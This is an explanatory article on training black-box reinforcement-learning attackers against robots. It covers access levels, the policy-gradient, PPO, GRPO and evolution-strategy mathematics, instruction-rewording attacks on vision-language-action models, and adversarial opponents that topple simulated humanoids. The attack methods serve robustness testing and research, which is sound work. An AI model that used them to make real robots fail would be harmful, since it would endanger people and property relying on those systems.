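# Black-box reinforcement-learning attackers against robots: training on rollout rewards alone

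## What is a rollout-only attacker, and what does it need from its target?

A rollout-only attacker is a program that learns to make a robot fail by changing the robot's inputs or surroundings, letting the robot run, and recording how the run ends. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Engineers use such attackers mainly to find a robot's weaknesses before deployment.

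Suppose a simulated robot arm is instructed to pick up the bowl next to the plate and move it. The attacker can edit only the wording of that instruction. It cannot see the neural network that drives the arm, and it gets no feedback while it edits. The arm then acts on the edited instruction for a couple of hundred movements. The attacker gets its score only when the arm has finished or run out of time. The score is one if the arm failed at a task that it completes under the original wording, and zero otherwise. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, trained an attacker in essentially this setup. Training is difficult because the attacker has only this one score to judge all of its edits by.

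The network controlling the arm is a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The policy under attack is called the victim, and its parameters stay fixed while the attacker trains. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption in *Adversarial Policies*, arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining could introduce new faults. A rollout is one complete run of the victim on a task, from reset to success, failure or time limit, and a clean rollout is one without any attack. Most attackers train in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it move.

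In the bowl example the victim is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns camera images into numerical features, a large language model combines them with the written instruction, and a decoder produces the robot's next movements. Some VLAs also take in the positions of the robot's own joints. Much of the work on attacking VLAs uses LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for research on robots that keep learning new skills. Attack studies usually report results on four of its suites, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

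Every attack also has an attack budget, which limits how much the attacker may change. Wu and colleagues allow at most 200 character edits to an instruction and four uses of the editing tools. Without a budget, an attacker could make changes too extreme to reveal anything about how the robot copes with ordinary use. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 10,000-newton push on a 50-kilogram walking robot. Sometimes a limit on size is not enough, because a small change can alter the task itself. If an attacker that rearranges the table moves the bowl away from the plate, "the bowl next to the plate" no longer describes anything. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore repairs each proposed scene by moving the objects just enough to make the instruction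 true again.

### Levels of access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning models by what the attacker reads from the victim. The scheme also applies to robots, with one category added at the bottom.

A white-box attack needs the most access because it uses the victim's weights. From the weights, an attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the victim's error. The attacker can then adjust thousands of pixels at once in the direction that most increases the error. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, repeats this step and brings the image back within the attack budget each time. On a robot, though, the victim's weights only provide the gradient up to the next action. To calculate how a pixel affects where the bowl ends up, the attacker would also need derivatives of the physics at every step in between.

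With one level less access, the attacker can read output probabilities but not weights. It can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how those probabilities change. Whether a VLA provides them depends on its decoder. Li and colleagues distinguish models that pick each action from a fixed vocabulary, with a probability for every entry, from models that regress a continuous action directly or transform random noise into one (flow matching). A flow-matching model has no readily available list of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed their search to work without action probabilities, so it runs on both types.

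An attacker with access only to actions can record what the victim did but cannot measure how close it came to doing something else. Gleave and colleagues assume this level of access, in which the attacker can sample the victim's actions without limit but cannot see its weights or activations. The attacker can still use recorded actions to train a surrogate, a model that imitates the victim, then compute gradients on the surrogate and try the resulting attack on the real victim.

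At the lowest level of access, the attacker learns only whether the robot completed the task after each rollout, and perhaps how many steps it took or how often it collided with something. The attacker can only compare finished attempts and make the better ones more likely.

Some published methods span more than one access level. Zhao and colleagues score a scene by how often the victim fails in it, which requires only outcomes, but they also read the victim's internal activations to keep the scenes varied, which requires an open model. (Their search is evolutionary, so it would not count as a rollout-only attacker in any case.) The label "black-box" is also imprecise. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box adversary as one that can supply language, move objects or query the victim's outputs. That description fits every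 level below white-box, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether an attack used probabilities, actions or outcomes.

### What the attacker still needs

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the most explicit list of requirements. The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, which they received as a compiled program whose internal state they could not inspect. Their tester needed functions to reset the simulator to the same starting state, advance it by one step, and check whether the run had ended. At each step the simulator also reported how probable the latest random disturbance was, whether a failure had occurred, and a miss distance, meaning how near the run had come to a failure. The miss distance is optional, but without it the tester cannot tell which harmless runs came closer to failure, and the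 search can take much longer. Since the team could not save and restore the hidden state, they returned to an earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the same sequence of random seeds.

A simulated robot is easy to reset between attempts, but with a physical robot somebody has to put the objects back. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes physical trials as slow, expensive and potentially unsafe. To greatly reduce the number of real runs, it collects a limited set of rollouts with known outcomes, trains a surrogate on them, and lets the attacker practise on the surrogate. Each virtual attempt takes its outcome from the most similar recorded rollout, so the quality of what the attacker learns depends on the recordings.

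The failure signal also needs to be defined carefully. This is easy for a walking robot, where Shi and colleagues count a fall or a collision of the robot's trunk as a failure. For an arm, the test must separate failures that the attack caused from those that would have happened anyway. Wu and colleagues therefore run a clean rollout first and give the attacker no credit for a task failure if the clean rollout also failed. The same victim can also succeed and fail in the same scene by chance, so Zhao and colleagues run four rollouts in each scene to estimate a failure rate.

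The attacker also needs many runs. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million simulated time steps, which was still less than 3% of what the victims' training had taken. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need under 1,000 queries, but a rollout involves much more than a query. A query to an image classifier is a single pass through a network, whereas the clean rollouts of the six VLAs that Wu and colleagues tested on LIBERO averaged about 184 actions each. The rollout budget, the number of rollouts a method may use while it searches or trains, is therefore often the most important limit.

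Some attackers also need the robot's state, depending on when they act. An attacker that edits an instruction acts once, before the robot moves. One that pushes a walking robot acts continually and has to time its pushes, so Shi and colleagues gave it the same observations as the walking controller in their first experiment.

A "black-box" attacker still has some information about its target. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the attacker receives the current state of the environment at every step and a signal for whether the victim succeeded. It has no access to the victim's architecture, weights, activations, training settings or training reward. Zheng, Ma and colleagues consider an earlier method to have relaxed the black-box assumption because it used the victim's training reward, which plays no part once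 the robot is in service. Even without that reward, the attacker has information that a stranger would seldom have about somebody else's robot, such as its exact joint velocities. Testers can read these directly from their own simulator, so the assumptions suit a testing tool better than a realistic intruder.

### Why testers accept the restriction

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) rates white-box attacks, which use gradients, as the most potent for finding worst cases. It rates black-box attacks, which do without gradients, as often weaker because they depend on extensive trial and error. Testers accept this weakness for several reasons.

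Attackers often have to rely on rollouts alone because the target is closed. *AdvNav* (2026) attacks agents that navigate by camera and written directions, and one of its targets runs on GPT-4V, a commercial model whose weights OpenAI does not publish. Lee and colleagues faced the same limit with their compiled binary, although their purpose was to help validate the system.

Access to the victim's weights would not be enough to compute gradients of the outcome, because the outcome also depends on how the simulator responds to the victim's actions. Most simulators compute the next state without supplying derivatives, and contact makes the underlying motion abrupt. For example, a gripper either catches the rim of the bowl or slides past it. A method that learns from samples needs only the next state from the simulator. Lee and colleagues point out that this lets testers embed whole software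 systems in the simulation without modifying them.

An attacker cannot simply follow a gradient through an instruction as it could through an image, because words are discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there is no word a tenth of the way from "bowl" to "plate". NIST lists this discreteness among the main challenges of attacking language systems, along with the need to preserve meaning. Reinforcement learning can handle discrete edits because it only has to try an edit and score the result.

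The last reason is convenience, which may matter most in practice. Sagar and colleagues designed their tester to need only rollouts, so that it would work on any manipulation policy, whatever its architecture or training method. A laboratory that replaces its robot's model every few months can keep using the same test.

### What an attacker can change

- Another body: the attacker steers an opponent that shares the space with the victim, as in the simulated games of Gleave and colleagues.
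- Forces: it pushes the robot's trunk or feet, which Shi and colleagues could do only in simulation.
- Sensor readings: it adds small errors to what the robot measures, such as its own tilt.
- Commands: it takes the operator's place and varies the speed and turning rate that the robot should follow.
- Scene: it moves objects, the camera or the light, or recolours the table; Zhao and colleagues describe each scene with 25 such numbers.
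- Instruction: it rewords the task, as in *SABER* and in the work of Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*.

The choice among these should depend on what goes wrong in real use. Shi and colleagues attacked the estimate of the robot's orientation because it drifts in practice, and left the joint sensors alone because modern ones are almost free of error. Robots have other weak points besides these six. Liu and colleagues identify twelve attack surfaces in robots built on large AI models, including training data, long-term memory and network links. Of the 58 attack studies they count up to August 2026, 29 involve cameras and other sensors and only two involve memory or retrieved context.

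### Origins

The approach grew out of aviation safety and research on game-playing agents. Lee and colleagues first described adaptive stress testing in 2015 as a way to search simulated flights for the most likely path to a near mid-air collision, and they reported their findings to the developers of ACAS X. In 2019 Gleave and colleagues, working on game-playing agents, trained one simulated humanoid to defeat another purely by how it moved. They did this because earlier attacks on learned agents had mostly altered the agent's camera image directly, which an outsider can rarely do. By 2024 Shi and colleagues had used learned attacks against a real four-legged robot, and in 2026 Tong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues applied them to the instructions that VLAs follow.

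## How can the attacker learn when no gradient passes through the victim?

Rollout-only attackers still use gradients. The attacker is usually a neural network, and each training step computes how the attacker's weights affect the probability of the choices it just made. Training never differentiates through what follows a choice, including the victim's decisions, the simulated physics and the score. Wu and colleagues, for example, run the robot's VLA and the simulator as black boxes and update only a small set of extra weights attached to the language model that edits the instruction. Training therefore gives the attacker no information about why an edit worked.

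### The victim becomes part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player game. At each step the game is in a state $s$, the attacker chooses an action $a_\alpha$ and the victim chooses an action $a_v$. A transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and a reward function $R_\alpha$ gives the attacker's reward. Games are hard to solve in general because each player's best move depends on a rival who may adapt. This victim cannot adapt. Its policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed, so in any given state it draws its action from the same distribution every time, and the attacker can treat it like gravity or friction:

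$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_v,s'),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)$$

The functions on the left take only the attacker's action as input because they now include the victim's action. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement-learning problem with one decision-maker. Gleave and colleagues add that the attacker cannot calculate a solution, even if the tester wrote the simulator and knows $T$ exactly. $T_\alpha$ also contains the victim's policy, which the attacker cannot read, so it has to learn from trials.

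The same reduction works for an attacker that falsifies sensor readings. In the version that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, use, the attacker's action is a false state $\hat a$, which must lie within a permitted distance of the true state $s$. The victim reacts to the false state while the physics continues from the true one:

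$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat a)=\sum_{a}\pi_v(a\mid\hat a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. When the victim is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy under mild conditions, so a worst possible attacker of this kind exists. Zhang and colleagues compute one exactly for an agent that walks across a small grid. The attacker makes an otherwise perfect agent walk into a trap repeatedly by shifting the agent's apparent position one square. On larger problems a neural network can only approximate the worst attacker, so the victim's worst-case reward may be lower than the reward measured under attack.

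The reduction depends on the victim staying fixed, because retraining it would change $T_\alpha$ while the attacker was still learning. A victim with memory also complicates the reduction, because its memory counts as part of the environment's state but the attacker cannot see it. The victim can therefore react differently to the same visible situation. Most of the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had this kind of memory, since they were recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

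### Deriving the policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the attacker's weights, and let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the attacker chooses action $a$ in state $s$. A rollout $\tau$ is a sequence of states and attacker's actions, and its probability is a product of everything that had to happen along the way:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,T_\alpha(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

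Training should raise the average score $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the score of a finished rollout. The score is just a recorded number, so $\theta$ appears only in the probability:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$$

Nobody can evaluate this sum, because it runs over every possible rollout. It is also not yet an average, so sampling rollouts would not estimate it. The log-derivative identity solves this. Since the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, it follows that $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting this puts the probability back in front and turns the sum into an average over rollouts:

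$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum, which separates the attacker from everything else:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log p(s_0)}_{=\,0}+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\underbrace{\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log T_\alpha(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{=\,0}$$

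This is the line where the derivatives of the victim and the simulator drop out. Both sit inside $T_\alpha$, and neither contains $\theta$: a change to the attacker's weights leaves the victim's weights and the laws of physics as they were. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) marks the same two zeros in a derivation for training language models. The result is an estimator known as REINFORCE:

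$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Despite the zeros, the attacker still influences which rollouts occur and how they score, and it can observe both. According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), the probability of each choice must vary smoothly with the attacker's weights, but the outcome may change abruptly, and nobody needs to know the simulator's probabilities.

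An invented example shows how the estimator works. Suppose an attacker can alter either the noun or the verb of an instruction, and picks the noun with probability $p=0.5$. Altering the noun makes the robot fail 40% of the time and altering the verb 10%, though the attacker knows neither figure. If a rollout scores 1 when the robot fails and 0 when it succeeds, the average score is $0.4p+0.1(1-p)$, so its true slope with respect to $p$ is 0.3. The derivative of the log-probability is $1/p=2$ for a noun edit and $-1/(1-p)=-2$ for a verb edit. The estimator multiplies this derivative by the score, so each rollout contributes +2 if a noun edit led to failure, −2 if a verb edit did, and 0 if the robot succeeded. These cases have probabilities 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, so the average contribution is $0.4-0.1=0.3$, which is the true slope.

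### Differentiating the whole chain instead

The alternative is to follow the effect of the attack through every component. If the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the victim's camera image, the chain rule for a single step gives

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\cdot\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a_v}\cdot\frac{\partial a_v}{\partial\delta}\cdot\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}$$

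From left to right, the factors are the derivatives of the score, the simulator, the victim and the attacker. In a full rollout, each state also affects the next, so the products grow longer with every step. If all the factors exist and behave smoothly, multiplying these derivatives usually gives a more precise gradient estimate than REINFORCE. Schulman, Heess and colleagues note that REINFORCE tends to have higher variance, meaning its estimates scatter more widely around the true gradient, and that this variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled quantities.

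If the score records only success or failure, the first factor in the chain is zero almost everywhere. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple case in which the score is 1 if a setting plus some random noise is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The score is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its derivative is zero at almost every sampled point. Averaging more samples still gives exactly zero, even though raising the setting raises the average score. REINFORCE avoids this because it compares the scores of samples on both sides of the threshold. Replacing the step with a steep ramp, as many simulators do for contact and friction, may not help either, because almost every sample misses the ramp and the estimates agree closely with each other but are still wrong.

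Researchers disagree about how much such jumps matter in practice. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) blended the two kinds of estimate on standard robot-control tasks, giving more weight at each time step to the one with the lower variance. The blend performed well without checking for discontinuities, and they concluded that noise was the bigger obstacle in those settings. But their controllers earned rewards throughout a run. An attacker that scores only when the robot fails would still start from a zero derivative, even with full access to a smooth simulator. It would also need a graded score, such as the final distance between the bowl and its target.

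### Baselines and advantages

The REINFORCE estimate is correct on average but noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it reinforces every action in a rollout in proportion to the same total score, whether or not the action contributed to that score. If a failed attack scores 0 and a successful one scores 1, failures add nothing to the estimate, so the attacker learns only from its successes.

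Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score reduces the noise. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action chosen, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching chapter on policy optimisation, derives this from the fact that probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

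In the noun-and-verb example, the average score is 0.25. With this average as the baseline, an edit that makes the robot fail counts as +0.75 and one that does not counts as −0.25, so unsuccessful edits now become less likely. The average gradient is still 0.3, but the variance of a single-rollout estimate falls from 0.91 to 0.66.

A better baseline depends on the current state. A push that knocks over a robot that is already stumbling deserves less credit than a push that knocks over one that is walking steadily. The advantage of an action measures this credit as the expected score after taking the action in a given state, minus the expected score from the same state under the attacker's usual behaviour. Many algorithms train a second network, the value network, to estimate the expected score from each state under that usual behaviour, and use its estimate as the baseline.

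### PPO

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of rollouts for one update and then discards it, because the data came from the attacker's policy before the update. This is wasteful when every data point requires running a robot. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking more steps on the same batch often produces destructively large changes to the policy.

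PPO makes several passes over each batch possible by limiting how much any one action can contribute. It tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the current weights and its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the attacker that collected the data:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

PPO then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

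Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$, a common setting, and an action had probability 0.10 before the update. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability helps only until it reaches 0.08. When an update moves the probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects the mistake at full strength.

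Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, it averaged −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with PPO at the same clipping range. They ran eight copies of the simulator in parallel, collected 16,384 time steps per batch and made four passes over each batch. At that size, 20 million steps amount to about 1,220 batches. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

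### GRPO

PPO's value network becomes a burden when the attacker is a large language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO for training a model to solve mathematics problems, observes that the value network is usually about as large as the model itself. It is also hard to train when only the end of an answer receives a score. GRPO removes it. The model produces a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the group's average score serves as the baseline:

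$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For a robot attacker the "question" is one task in one starting scene, and each "answer" is a complete attack. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in attack $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat A_i$. The objective applies PPO's clipping to each token:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\}\right]$$

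Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attack $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its $t$-th token. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training.

Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks on one task and two of them make the robot fail. The scores are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is $2/8=0.25$. The squared deviations are $0.75^2=0.5625$ for each success and $0.25^2=0.0625$ for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are therefore

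$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx-0.58$$

The update raises the probability of every token in the two successful attacks, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, with weight 0.58. The eight advantages therefore sum to zero. If a successful attack contained one decisive edit and one useless edit, the update makes both more probable. The useless edit should lose this gain over many groups, because it will appear at about the same rate in unsuccessful attacks as in successful ones.

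Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the eight attacks had worked, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each of the others would have received −0.38. If six had worked, each success would have received only +0.58. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

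GRPO saves memory but needs more samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that users often run it with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and a robot attacker using groups of that size would need 64 attacked rollouts per task. The clean rollout adds little to that total, since Wu and colleagues run it once and reuse the result for the whole group.

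### Evolution strategies

PPO and GRPO explore by varying the attacker's actions. Evolution strategies vary its weights instead, and thereby avoid differentiating even the attacker. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, add random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to all the weights at once, scaled by a step size $\sigma$, and run an episode to obtain the score $F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)$. (This $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers, unrelated to PPO's clipping range.) After many such trials, they move the weights towards the noise that scored well:

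$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

This formula comes from the same log-derivative identity. The random choice is now the whole set of weights, drawn from a bell curve centred on $\theta$, and the derivative of that curve's log-probability is $\epsilon/\sigma$. The victim and the simulator again enter the formula only through a recorded score. Salimans and colleagues test each noise vector twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted from them. If adding the vector makes the robot fall and subtracting it does not, the weights move in the direction of that vector.

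In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) use a simplified version of this two-sided update that was competitive with leading methods on simulated walking. They point out that both families of methods use the same information, the states and rewards from rollouts of fixed policies. Despite the similar names, these methods perturb the attacker's weights, whereas the random and evolutionary searches that testers often compare with learned attackers vary the attacks themselves.

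The choice between the two kinds of noise depends partly on how many decisions the attacker makes. The REINFORCE estimate sums one term per decision, so its variance grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions. Evolution strategies draw their noise once per rollout, so this source of variance stays the same however long the rollout lasts. However, they can need a lot of data. Salimans and colleagues matched an established policy-gradient method on most Atari games, but needed between three and ten times as much data. This is a serious drawback when the attacker is limited to few rollouts, but less so when the tester can run hundreds of simulators at once.

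### One choice or many

For a one-shot attacker, which fixes the wording of the instruction or the layout of the scene in advance, the entire rollout collapses into a single random score, and the gradient is simply

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{attack}\mid\text{task})\big]$$

The arm may then make 200 movements, but the attacker chooses none of them, so they add no terms to the estimate. The whole attack gets the credit for the outcome. GRPO suits this case because the tester can reset the same scene and try several complete attacks on it.

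A one-shot attack can still consist of several smaller choices. Wu and colleagues' attacker decides where to edit, applies the change and may then edit again, all before the rollout begins. GRPO gives all of these choices the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each intermediate step of an answer separately, but it is hard to apply to instructions because the robot moves only after the last edit. The tester can't observe the outcome of a half-finished attack without running an extra rollout.

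Step-by-step attackers choose again at every moment of the rollout, as the opponents of Gleave and colleagues do. They can react to the victim, but they have to work out which of several hundred actions brought it down. One standard remedy is to credit each action only with rewards that come after it. This does nothing when the only reward arrives at the end, because that reward comes after every action. The value network has to divide up the credit instead. Gleave and colleagues used a method called generalised advantage estimation, which measures how the predicted score changes at each step:

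$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V$ is the value network's prediction. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ controls how far ahead the estimate extends. Suppose a push raises $V$ from 0.2 to 0.6. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value that Gleave and colleagues used, the push immediately gets a credit of $0.99\times0.6-0.2\approx0.39$, although the robot has not yet fallen.

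These settings reduce noise but add some bias. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the $\lambda=0.95$ that Gleave and colleagues used, a change in the value prediction 50 steps after an action is weighted by less than 5% when computing that action's advantage. If an early nudge unbalances the robot much later, the nudge gets proper credit only once the value network has learned to recognise the first signs of lost balance. The discount also makes the attacker favour quick failures, because a win 200 steps away is worth only about 13% of an immediate one.

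## What have learned attackers done to simulated and real robot bodies?

Learned attackers have beaten simulated humanoids at games the humanoids had practised for hundreds of millions of steps, and have thrown a real four-legged robot off balance. These results come from two studies, published in 2019 and 2024, and later attacks on robot bodies build on them.

### Simulated humanoids, 2019

Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants has the same rules but four-legged bodies. Each player observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and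 the positions of its opponent's joints, without cameras.

The victims were strong players trained by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. The attacker controlled the opponent's body and learned only from whether it won. It trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker but never learned to block or even stand up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The attacker won 86% of 1,000 games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

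Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was confused simply because an opponent on the floor was unfamiliar. They used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. In Kick and Defend, however, the same two opponents won as many as 30 to 50% of games. A motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so a win rate in that game means little without this baseline.

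Recordings of the victims' network activations support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations during normal games, then measured how probable its activations were against other opponents. The attacker produced the least probable activations. A random opponent produced activations that were almost as improbable, but only the attacker won reliably.

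### What happens when the victim cannot see the attacker

The attacker could have won by physically obstructing the runner or by misleading it through the joint positions it observes. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The blocker's body was still there, but the runner could no longer observe its movements.

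| Runner | Games lost to the normal blocker | Games lost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

The masked runner won 99% of its games, so the attack works almost entirely through what the victim observes. If the attacker had won by getting in the way, the masked runner would have lost too. Masking doesn't solve the problem, though, because the masked runner does much worse against a blocker that really blocks. The pattern was similar but less clear in the other games.

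The result also undermines the idea that these players can be ranked by skill. The attacker beats the normal runner but loses to the masked one, even though the masked runner does worse against an ordinary opponent. Self-play relies, roughly, on the assumption that a player who keeps beating its earlier rivals is getting better overall. Here it produced a runner that could compete with a skilled blocker but lost to one lying on the floor. The runner lost 86% of its games to this attacker, so it would lose at least that share to its worst possible opponent. Retraining the runner protected it from this attacker but not from a new one trained in the same way.

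### Weaker results in Sumo

Because an attacker that lies down in Sumo Humans loses immediately, it learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

The attacker did even worse in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what it observes. The victim observes 15 numbers for an ant opponent's joint positions and 24 for a humanoid's. The comparison fits this explanation but does not isolate it, because four-legged and two-legged victims also differ in how easily they fall.

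Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, give a different reason for the poor results in Sumo Ants. A victim can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground before anyone touches it, so their attackers learned to settle for draws. They also compare the original method with two later improvements. One subtracts the victim's reward from the attacker's. The other adds an imitator, a model trained on the victim's recorded behaviour to predict its next action for the attacker. The table shows the percentage of games won, with the percentage won or drawn in brackets.

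| Game | Normal opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Victim's reward subtracted | Imitator added as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 89 (90) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 (38) | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 67 (67) |
| Sumo Humans | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo Ants | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

The imitator helped most in Sumo Humans, where it doubled the win rate, and made no difference in You Shall Not Pass. It learns from the victim's individual actions, so the attacker needs access to more than a record of wins and losses.

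In this comparison, the original method won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, well below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may come from selection, since they reported the best of five attackers trained from different random starting points, and a single training run may achieve less. The Sumo figures also depend on the rules. Gleave and colleagues changed the original game so that a player who falls without being touched loses, but such a fall can end in a draw in the version that Bui and colleagues describe.

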